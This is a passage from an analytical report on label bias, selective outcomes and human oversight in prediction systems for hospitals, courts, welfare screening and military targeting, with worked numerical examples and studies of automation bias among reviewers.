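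Measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local retraining at three Boston-area hospitals. Using only each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, as doctors would see them, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues found a much smaller drop, to 0.84, perhaps because their model had been trained on local patients.

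Any system that keeps rescoring the same people creates this problem. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each day of wrongly flagging a particular civilian. If the days are independent, the chance that it flags him at least once in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. A developer who reported only the daily rate would make the system look far safer than it was.

### Cost in place of illness

Some US health systems offer patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems used an algorithm sold by the company Optum to rank patients by need. Because need is hard to measure, the algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs instead. Cost was a proxy label for need, as rearrest is for crime when a court wants to predict it. The choice was reasonable in some ways, because sicker people tend to cost more. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the best-known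 study of the algorithm, told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost data are widely available and need no cleaning.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital with their bills, diagnoses and test results. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost less than White patients with the same illnesses because they received less care.

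Suppose that a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a White patient and $1,600 on each one of a Black patient, and that patients qualify for the programme at a predicted cost of $8,000. A White patient qualifies with four illnesses, but a Black patient needs five. Consider a Black patient with four illnesses, who would cost $8,000 with equal access to care but in fact costs $6,400. The error in the patient's score has two parts:

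score − need = (score − expected cost) + (expected cost − need)

A crude model might predict $6,900, for a total error of +$500 − $1,600 = −$1,100. More data or a better model would remove the $500 error, giving a prediction of exactly $6,400 and a total error of −$1,600. The better model's prediction is further from the patient's need, but it would score higher in testing because the developer would test it against cost.

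Adding inputs to a model that predicts cost can make its scores a worse measure of need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines this case to see how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected. A postcode, for instance, may help to predict cost because it indicates how easily people can reach a doctor. A model that uses it would predict cost better but give lower scores to sick people who live far from a clinic.

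The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to change the label from cost alone to a combination of cost and chronic illness. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical ranking with no disparity, which the new label did not achieve, would raise the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

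Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use information other than cost to select patients, as Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Doctors reviewed patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles and may have corrected some of the errors, but to do so they would have had to notice patients whom the algorithm had ranked too low. The new label is also imperfect, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

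An army's records can be distorted in a similar way. If the army monitors one district closely and another hardly at all, it will record more suspicious calls in the first, even if both have the same number of fighters.

### A trial that found a benefit

A more accurate model does not necessarily help patients, and a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts based on Epic's model were introduced. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and doctors who were more alert to the condition may have recorded milder cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, and doctors start recording another 50 mild cases who all survive, mortality falls from 20% to 13% even though the same number of people die.

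A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, MASAI, avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and gave the radiologists decision support (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that an interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it. This difference could have been due to chance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

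The later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work for radiologists and no significant rise in false positives. Finding cancers that would never have caused harm is not a benefit, but most of the additional ones were small and invasive, which is a sign of real benefit according to the paper. There were also 12% fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings. This reduction was not statistically significant and, like the other results, does not show that fewer women died, but it is good evidence that the software did not cause radiologists to miss more cancers.

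The trial could produce this evidence because Sweden already screened many women in the same way. Pathologists can confirm a cancer by examining tissue, so the trial could use the same agreed outcome for both groups. Follow-up also revealed some of the cancers that the readers had missed. The reported check of Lavender could not reveal people the system had missed, because staff looked only at people it had marked.

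### How targeting differs

| Question | Hospitals | Targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone observe the outcome? | Usually, although untreated sepsis may go unrecorded | Often not, especially for people the force did not attack |
| Who records it? | Doctors, laboratories and insurers | Mostly the force that carried out the attack |
| Does the setting repeat? | Yes, with thousands of similar patients a year | Only partly, since enemies, places and tactics change |
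| Can the person contest the result? | Often, if they know about it | Almost never before a strike |

The first difference matters least for object recognition. An army could run a version of the Swedish trial by giving half of its analysts a vehicle detector and comparing both groups' answers with the positions of vehicles it had parked itself. It could not check in the same way whether a man was a lawful target, because no laboratory test can establish that.

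Hospitals also have a stake in what their records show. University of Michigan IHPI notes that they bill for sepsis inconsistently and that federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates. Obermeyer and colleagues could still find the bias because the bills and the medical tests were separate records of the same patients. Outside groups can sometimes provide a second record of a strike, as Airwars did when it identified the dead at Minab, but they can establish names and ages more easily than whether someone belonged to an armed group.

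Even hospitals differ from one another more than they seem to. Epic's original sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital can run a new model silently for six months before relying on it, but an army in the first weeks of a war has no comparable period to test whether its old threshold still works.

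Patients whom Optum's algorithm ranked too low probably never knew they had a score, so a right to complain would not have helped them much. A false sepsis alert is easier to correct because a doctor can examine the patient and order another test, although wrong advice from software can mislead doctors too. A man whom a system marks as a militant cannot ask for a second check. Barakat, who survived the helicopter attack near Barisha, could give his account only afterwards.

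## Bail and welfare-fraud algorithms: outcomes recorded for only some cases

American bail judges learn much less about outcomes than hospitals do. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether he returned to court and whether the police arrested him again. If the judge detains him, nobody finds out what he would have done if released. Such data have selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which cases have recorded outcomes.

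The data have gaps because of defendants' poverty as well as the judge's view of the risk. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, some defendants stay in jail because they cannot pay the bail the judge set.

### What the released defendants cannot show

Suppose 200 defendants have identical records, with the same age, charge and number of earlier arrests. A judge releases 100 of them, and 10 fail to return to court. A model trained on these outcomes will assign a 10% risk to everyone with that record.

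But the judge also saw things that the record leaves out, such as a threat shouted at a witness, and may have detained the other 100 because of them. If 60 of those would have failed to return, the true risk for the whole group is 70 in 200, or 35%. The data don't show how many of the detained would have failed to return. It could be any number from 0 to 100, so the true risk could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. With 200,000 such defendants, the model would estimate the 10% more precisely, but the range would be just as wide.

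Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, explain that researchers cannot assume detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record if judges act on information that the algorithm lacks. The missing outcomes also limit testing. If an algorithm would release 20 people whom the judge jailed, nobody can check whether it was right about them.

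### Using lenient judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way round this, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It relies on judges differing in leniency, and on courts that assign cases more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Take a lenient judge who released 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom failed to return.
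2. Have the algorithm rank those 90 by risk, and pretend to detain the 20 riskiest.
3. Count the failures among the remaining 70. Their outcomes are all known. Say there were 9.
4. Compare this with a stricter judge who released 70 of 100 similar defendants, 12 of whom failed to return.

The algorithm releases as many people as the stricter judge, with three fewer failures. The 10 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained in the simulation, so nobody has to guess what they would have done if released. This also means that contraction cannot test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

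Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this approach to bail decisions in New York City, mostly measuring crime as failure to appear in court. In their simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The stricter judges had jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants.

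A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions, without seeing outcomes, also did better than the judges, probably because it learned their usual practice without their day-to-day inconsistency. So training on human decisions is not always a mistake, but the researchers could tell that the model did better only because they had outcomes to check its decisions against.

Later evidence is more mixed. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2024 reanalysis of the same data with weaker assumptions estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions where they made those mistakes improved outcomes, but whether to replace every decision depended on how one weighs jail against crime. The first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases and a simpler risk score, found no significant change in judges' errors, although judges followed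 the score's recommendation 70% of the time. The 24.7% figure is therefore an estimate of what a better model could do if judges obeyed it, and no court is known to have achieved that result.

### The COMPAS dispute

US courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial risk score, for more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have received a higher-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

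Both claims can be true. Suppose the police later rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 70% of the people who are later rearrested, and 70% of the people it flags are rearrested. It flags 50 people in the first group, including 15 of the 50 who are not rearrested (30%). It flags 20 people in the second group, including 6 of the 80 who are not rearrested (7.5%). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, except in highly unusual circumstances, no model can satisfy every measure of fairness when the groups' base rates differ.

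The base rates may be wrong, because rearrest is only a proxy for crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use failure to appear in court, which depends less on where the police patrol.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tested its welfare algorithm for this kind of bias before relying on it. Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, screened new welfare applications and flagged some for investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes. More than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a problem.

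The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out nationality, gender and age. The label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). The training data contained investigation results only for applications that had aroused suspicion. If caseworkers rarely suspected self-employed decorators, for example, the data would have included few examples showing which decorators hid income.

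This selection also distorted the base rate. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the population. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, or odds of about 1.27 to 1. If the training data differed from the population only in its base rate, an applicant just above the threshold had odds of about 1.27 × 7/93 of deserving the label, or roughly a 9% chance.

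The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants and the third suggests bias against Dutch ones, much as in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose to equalise the figures in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. To do this, it reweighted the training data. Among applicants labelled "investigation-worthy", it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other applicants.

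On the test data, this removed most of the gap in wrongful flags but widened the gap in the third row. Before the pilot, the city stated in the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model assessed applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The 2023 pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, contradicted both statements. Smart Check increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later explained that continuing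 with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports considers the threshold too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. The new applicants may have differed from the people caseworkers had investigated before, so that a correction fitted to the earlier group overshot in the new one. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 women and 66 of 800 men, the gap would be about as large as the one reported, and ordinary random variation could produce it.

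After stopping the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions were also unfair. By the city's own analysis, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The department could have obtained better labels. Until 2007 it had visited every applicant at home, which was intrusive but would have produced an outcome for each of them. Investigating a small random sample would have served nearly the same purpose while intruding on fewer applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies an alternative, in which a second model predicts the missing outcomes so that fairness can be assessed for the whole population. This avoids the extra investigations but makes the assessment depend on the accuracy of the predictions.

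### When the attacker records the outcome

When a court releases a defendant on bail, it can learn what the defendant does next. A force that attacks someone cannot learn what that person would have done, and if it holds fire it may never learn who the person was. The label for a strike therefore usually comes from the attacking force's own opinion of the people it killed.

A similar problem arises in medicine when doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect the patient not to recover. Nobody then learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates as substitute labels in such cases. It warns that statistical corrections are hard to justify when outcomes are missing because of the same judgements the model is meant to support.

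On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone struck a car in Kabul. No learned model is known to have picked out the car. The Pentagon said it had targeted an Islamic State suicide bomber who threatened troops at the airport, and the top US general called the strike "righteous", according to Algemeiner's *US Says Kabul Drone Strike Killed 10 Civilians, Including Children* (2021). On 17 September the military admitted it had killed as many as ten civilians, seven of them children. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, names all ten, including the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, three of his children and a two-year-old. The supposed explosives in Ahmadi's car were probably water bottles, according to The Week's *Pentagon admits August drone strike killed 10 Afghans, likely no ISIS-K operatives*.

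For 19 days the official account called the strike a success. A developer collecting training data then would have had footage of an aid worker's car labelled "suicide bomber". Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union said that public attention set this case apart from many others in Afghanistan (ACLU, 2021). In Amnesty International UK's *USA* (2021), Brian Castner says that many similar strikes in Syria, Iraq and Somalia happened "out of the spotlight". Labels from those strikes are less likely to be corrected, especially when the military rejects a survivor's claim, as it did with Barakat's after the Barisha raid.

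Official totals can also differ widely from independent ones. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars had counted at least 224 civilians killed in the American bombing of Yemen that spring alone. Airwars relies heavily on local reports and the Pentagon on its own intelligence, so different standards of evidence may explain some of the gap. But if Airwars is right, US records either omit at least 71 dead civilians or list them as something else. The Pentagon's count also excludes deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, so a dataset built from it would record no civilian deaths from those strikes, even if some of the dead were civilians.

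### How the errors feed back

Let q be the share of the people a force kills who really are fighters, and m the share of the dead civilians whom it records as fighters. The share of fighters in its records is then

r = q + m(1 − q)

If the force misrecords three-quarters of the civilians it kills, m is 0.75, with these results:

| Fighters among the dead | Fighters in the records |
|---|---|
| 60% | 90% |
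| 30% | 82.5% |
| None | 75% |

A system that selected only civilians would still appear to be right three times out of four. If developers train the next model on these records, it will learn the figures in the right-hand column. Suppose 60% of the men killed because of a travel pattern were fighters. The new model will score that pattern 0.90, more men will exceed the threshold, and their deaths will enter the records in the same way.

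*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simplified example of how extreme this can become. A model accepts only one type of person, and every outcome it then observes is positive. Cases that might have shown the model to be wrong never enter the data. When developers retrain it on the observed outcomes alone, the loss keeps falling as the model's one adjustable number rises, so training pushes that number to the highest value allowed.

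Wrongly labelling a dead person as a militant can also cast suspicion on living people. If Ahmadi had remained in the records as a militant, his colleagues would have counted as frequent contacts of a known militant, and any model that scores people by their contacts would have raised their scores. There is no public evidence that a military has trained a model on its casualty records, but they are attractive training data because they are already labelled.

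### Why there are no lenient judges in war

Contraction would not work for military targeting, even though a commander who often holds fire may resemble a lenient judge. Courts assign cases at random, while commanders face different enemies in different places. A court can also see whether a released defendant appears, but what a man does after a commander spares him may not show whether he was a fighter at the time. He may have been a fighter even if he goes home and never fires a shot, or a civilian even if he joins an armed group a month later because a strike killed his brother. An army could not ethically create the missing comparison by choosing at random whom to attack.

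*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another method, used in earlier work, that fills in missing outcomes by assuming a bad one when several decision-makers consistently reject a case. In targeting, this would mean recording a dead man as a fighter because three analysts approved the strike, even if they had all read the same outdated file.

### Labels from independent investigators

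Independent casualty investigations could supply some of the missing labels. Investigators can interview relatives, check identity documents and collect photographs, and they don't have to defend the decision to attack. In Kabul, the victims' ages alone would have shown that most of the dead were children. Adding such findings to the training data would lower m, the share of dead civilians recorded as fighters, which causes the false confidence in the table.

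However, investigators usually go where someone has reported civilian deaths and where they can travel safely, so their labels are selective too. Suppose a force carries out 200 strikes. Investigators examine the 40 with the most serious allegations and find that 30 killed the wrong people. The error rate for all 200 is probably well below 75%, but nobody can say how far below. A model trained on the 40 could also learn to associate civilians with places that have journalists and good phone coverage.

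Choosing the 40 strikes at random would largely solve this. If investigators then found 10 mistaken strikes, the rate for all 200 would probably be between about 15% and 40%. The military would have to give them access to sites and files for strikes that nobody had complained about. They would still be unable to classify some of the dead, since families may not know of a relative's role in an armed group or may hide it.

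## Using machine learning to prevent mistaken strikes

Casualty investigations also show how people choose wrong targets when no machine learning is involved. Those mistakes are the best argument for using machine learning in targeting. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, propose using machine learning to warn forces about civilians they have overlooked. They wrote the report for CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military.

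### How people choose the wrong target

CNA's analysts have studied about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and other countries, and Larry Lewis wrote many of the resulting reports. US forces in Afghanistan at first assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine military target. In about half of the incidents, however, the force had mistaken the civilians for the enemy, which a more precise weapon would not prevent.

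Some of these mistakes are misperceptions, in which a person's appearance or behaviour seems threatening. At checkpoints, for example, soldiers used green lasers to warn drivers to stop. Some drivers took green to mean "go", and soldiers fired when the cars kept coming. Other mistakes are misassociations, in which someone attaches correct information about an enemy to the wrong person or place. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a pilot matched a report of a threat to the location of friendly troops and civilians, and attacked them.

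Armies can prevent some of these mistakes without software. US forces caused more than 500 civilian casualties at Iraqi checkpoints and around convoys in the first half of 2005, and the number fell significantly after they changed tactics. In Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20% in the year after commanders adopted measures based on CNA's analysis. But when forces there stopped firing warning shots because a few had hit civilians, overall harm rose, since soldiers had lost one of their few ways to alert drivers.

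These incidents show how people make mistakes but not how often, because a collection of harmful strikes leaves out the correct decisions. The best-known figure for human accuracy, the 84% that Air Force Times compares with Maven's 60%, measures only object recognition. There seems to be no comparable figure for how often officers correctly judge who may be attacked, and it is hard to see how anyone would calculate one without agreement on the correct answers.

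### Arkin's standard

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a military robot only has to follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, not perfectly, and that soldiers under fire often follow them badly. A robot feels no anger, and because it does not need to protect itself, it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin added that it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe.

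Arkin's example was the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite failure. In 2003, tracking and identification errors by the Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and operators normally left the system on its automated settings.

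The standard is reasonable. If a machine killed fewer civilians for the same military result, refusing to use it because it sometimes fails would lead to more civilian deaths. But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose a staff plans 100 strikes and misidentifies 10 targets. If software halves the error rate but also lets the staff plan 1,000 strikes, the staff will misidentify 50.

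This worry is realistic. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, so the early record doesn't support Arkin's hope either. Arkin presented better-than-human conduct as a goal for research, and has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they achieve it.

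Machine errors are also more likely to repeat. If a model misclassifies a certain kind of well as a tunnel shaft, every copy of it will make the same error, whereas tired analysts will make different mistakes, some of which a colleague may catch.

### Four alarms

Militaries can use software to look for reasons not to attack, rather than to replace the person who identifies the target. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four such uses as promising starting points.

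| Alarm | What the software would do | Why people miss the problem | When it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrivals | Detect people or vehicles entering the target area | Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before firing | The person is under a roof or a tree |
| Changes since the damage estimate | Compare the images used to estimate civilian harm with the latest ones | The estimate describes one moment, possibly weeks earlier | A family came on foot and left no visible trace |
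| Swapped vehicle | Check that the vehicle under surveillance is still the original one | Nobody re-examines a target after identifying it | The two cars are the same model and colour |
| Protected symbols | Find a red cross, red crescent or similar emblem | Operators concentrate on the threat, or use infrared, which makes colours hard to distinguish | The emblem is faded, or the building has none |

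The arrival of new people in the target area was among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. Crews in Afghanistan addressed this manually by zooming out before deciding to fire. Software like Maven's could watch the wider view continuously while the operator concentrates on the target.

The swapped-vehicle alarm could work by comparing lists of numbers that describe vehicles. Developers train a network to produce similar lists from images of the same car and dissimilar lists from images of different cars. The software stores the list for the car that analysts identified, then calculates a new list every few seconds for the car being tracked. If a suspect's car drives under a bridge and a similar car without a roof rack comes out, the distance between the lists should increase, and the alarm sounds if it exceeds a set threshold.

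The symbol alarm is the simplest, and Lewis and Ilachinski report that Australian forces have shown its usefulness in field experiments. Attackers should at least know that an emblem is present before they strike. The emblem alone does not determine whether the attack is lawful, because a hospital can lose its protection and fighters can misuse the sign.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose building a picture of normal civilian life around a target to address misperception, which none of the four alarms deals with directly. In misperception, the force sees the right person but draws the wrong conclusion about them. US forces count visits to suspected enemy locations against a person but have no similar process for visits that suggest innocence. Before the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021, the aid worker's car reportedly stopped at his organisation's premises. A map of humanitarian sites might have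 made that stop count in his favour, and an alarm for new arrivals might have given the crew more time to notice his family.

This fifth tool would be harder to build than the other four. Civilians in a war zone flee, queue for water and sleep in other people's cellars, so their peacetime routines are a poor guide to what they will do. A model trained on those routines could even make civilians look suspicious.

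### Why these tasks are easier to learn

Whether someone has walked into the target area is a question of fact, so labellers can answer it from video without knowing the law. If they disagree, they can replay the footage. An army can also test the software by sending its own staff across a training range or swapping two vehicles behind a barn.

In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski considered AI too narrow for open-ended work, such as planning a less dangerous way to achieve the same result. Current language models can draft such plans, but checking whether a plan is safer is still much harder than checking a count of people in a yard.

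A false alarm also costs much less than a false target. By the cost rule applied earlier to Lavender's scores, with C_P as the cost of a needless pause and C_M as the cost of failing to warn about a civilian, the software should raise the alarm whenever the probability p that a civilian is present satisfies

p > C_P / (C_P + C_M)

If failing to warn about a civilian is 99 times as bad as pausing a strike unnecessarily, a warning is justified once the probability of a civilian reaches 1%. Weighing the harms this way means requiring near certainty before an attack, but accepting very weak evidence for a warning.

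Suppose 1,000 strikes are planned and civilians enter the target area in 50 of them. The software detects the civilians in 40 of those 50 strikes and raises false alarms in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are right, a precision of about 30%. Using a list with that precision to choose whom to kill would be indefensible, but if each alarm only prompts a second look at a planned strike, the software saves civilians in up to 40 strikes and needlessly delays 95.

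Taking a second look often prevents a mistaken strike. Lewis and Ilachinski describe an attack helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be burying a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to fire, so they moved to get a better view and saw that the two were children.

Pausing a strike can do harm, though. Soldiers under fire may die while they wait for air support, and a commander may lose a target whom analysts spent months finding. People also stop responding to an alarm that is usually false. An alarm threshold that is sensible for a planned strike on a building could therefore be much too low for a strike to support ambushed troops.

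### When no alarm sounds

An operator can take the lack of an alarm as permission to strike. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the automation gave no alert. The lack of an alarm is some evidence that no civilians are present. In the example, civilians are present in 5% of strikes overall, but in only 10 of the 865 strikes without an alarm, or about 1.2%. That is reassuring as long as the software still detects 80% of arrivals.

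In unfamiliar terrain the software may detect far fewer civilians, and nothing on the screen would show the difference. The next table assumes that operators without the software would notice civilians in 30 of the 50 strikes and miss them in 20. It shows in how many strikes the force would miss civilians with the software, if the errors of people and software are independent.

| Who keeps watching | Software detects 80% | Software detects 30% |
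|---|---|---|
| Operator and software | 4 missed | 14 missed |
| Software only, because the operator relies on it | 10 missed | 35 missed |

The software helps in three of the four cases. In the fourth, it nearly doubles the number of strikes in which nobody notices the civilians, even though it never recommended an attack. The figure of 4 is optimistic, because dust or darkness would hamper the operator and the software at the same time.

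Users can make the same mistake with protected symbols. Most homes and schools carry no emblem, so a result of "no protected symbol found" gives almost no information about whether a building is civilian. Developers could reduce the danger by never displaying a green light and instead showing what the software has not checked, such as the inside of a building.

### Do reviewers catch wrong outputs?

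Every military described so far says that a person makes the final decision. This arrangement protects civilians only if the person can recognise a wrong output and is willing to reject it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine and "algorithm aversion" for unjustified rejection of one.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to distinguish their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. After most answers, they received advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could change their answer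 after seeing the advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this figure understates the advice's influence. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it differed from the participant's first answer in about half of the rounds, regardless of the participant's skill. If participants rarely changed an answer that matched the advice, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where the two differed.

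Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more likely to follow its advice. The estimated chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% in the middle of the scale and 16% at the top. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, by three to four percentage points. That is unfortunate for targeting, where hard cases most need an independent check.

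Switching was sometimes correct, since half of the advice was right. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Kahn and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university.

The cadets switched a little more than half as often as the civilians. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education and experience with AI may help people judge when to trust it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this.

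Skill at recognising aircraft probably explains only a small part of the difference in switching between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and so had little reason to trust themselves. But in the larger study, each additional correct practice round was associated with a drop in switching of only about one percentage point, and the cadets averaged just over one more correct round than the civilians. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

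Despite their good judgement, the cadets switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the source of the advice as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), with little difference between human and AI sources. Relying more on a tested system makes sense, but in this experiment the "tested" advice was no more accurate. Similarly, if an officer is told that a targeting system is 90% accurate but the test measured the wrong thing, good training will lead the officer to trust the system too much.

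Professional experience makes people less likely to accept wrong outputs, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists were doing a familiar task and could examine the images themselves, while an analyst who sees only a score and a summary has less evidence for recognising a wrong output.

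Better software can make reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong about 20 targets in 100, and suspicious reviewers catch 15 of the errors, so 5 get through. An improved version is wrong about only 5, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only one. Four errors still get through, although the software makes a quarter as many as before.

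A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best remedies make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Asking reviewers to answer before they see the machine's output is probably not enough, because the participants in both aircraft experiments did that and many still changed their answers. They had no second source to consult. A targeting reviewer would need one, such as recent images or a map of schools, and enough time to use it.

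### Speed, and the changes after Minab

Much targeting software is meant to reduce that time. Admiral Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI helps planners do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One (2026). Kahn and colleagues cite an exercise from before the Iran war in which an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 presumably did clerical work that is no longer needed, but a smaller staff also means fewer people who might recognise a building as a school.

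Defense One concludes from the Minab school strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The experiments support this warning insofar as they show that approval alone is weak evidence of an independent check. They do not show how much time a proper check needs, because participants had at most ten seconds for the first answer and could not look anything up.

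Even reviewers with plenty of time can make mistakes, and software could do some of their checking. According to The Decoder, some experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare entries with public services such as Google Maps and flag suspicious ones for human review. Such a comparison would probably have flagged a site like the Minab school, which had a visible playground and an online presence.

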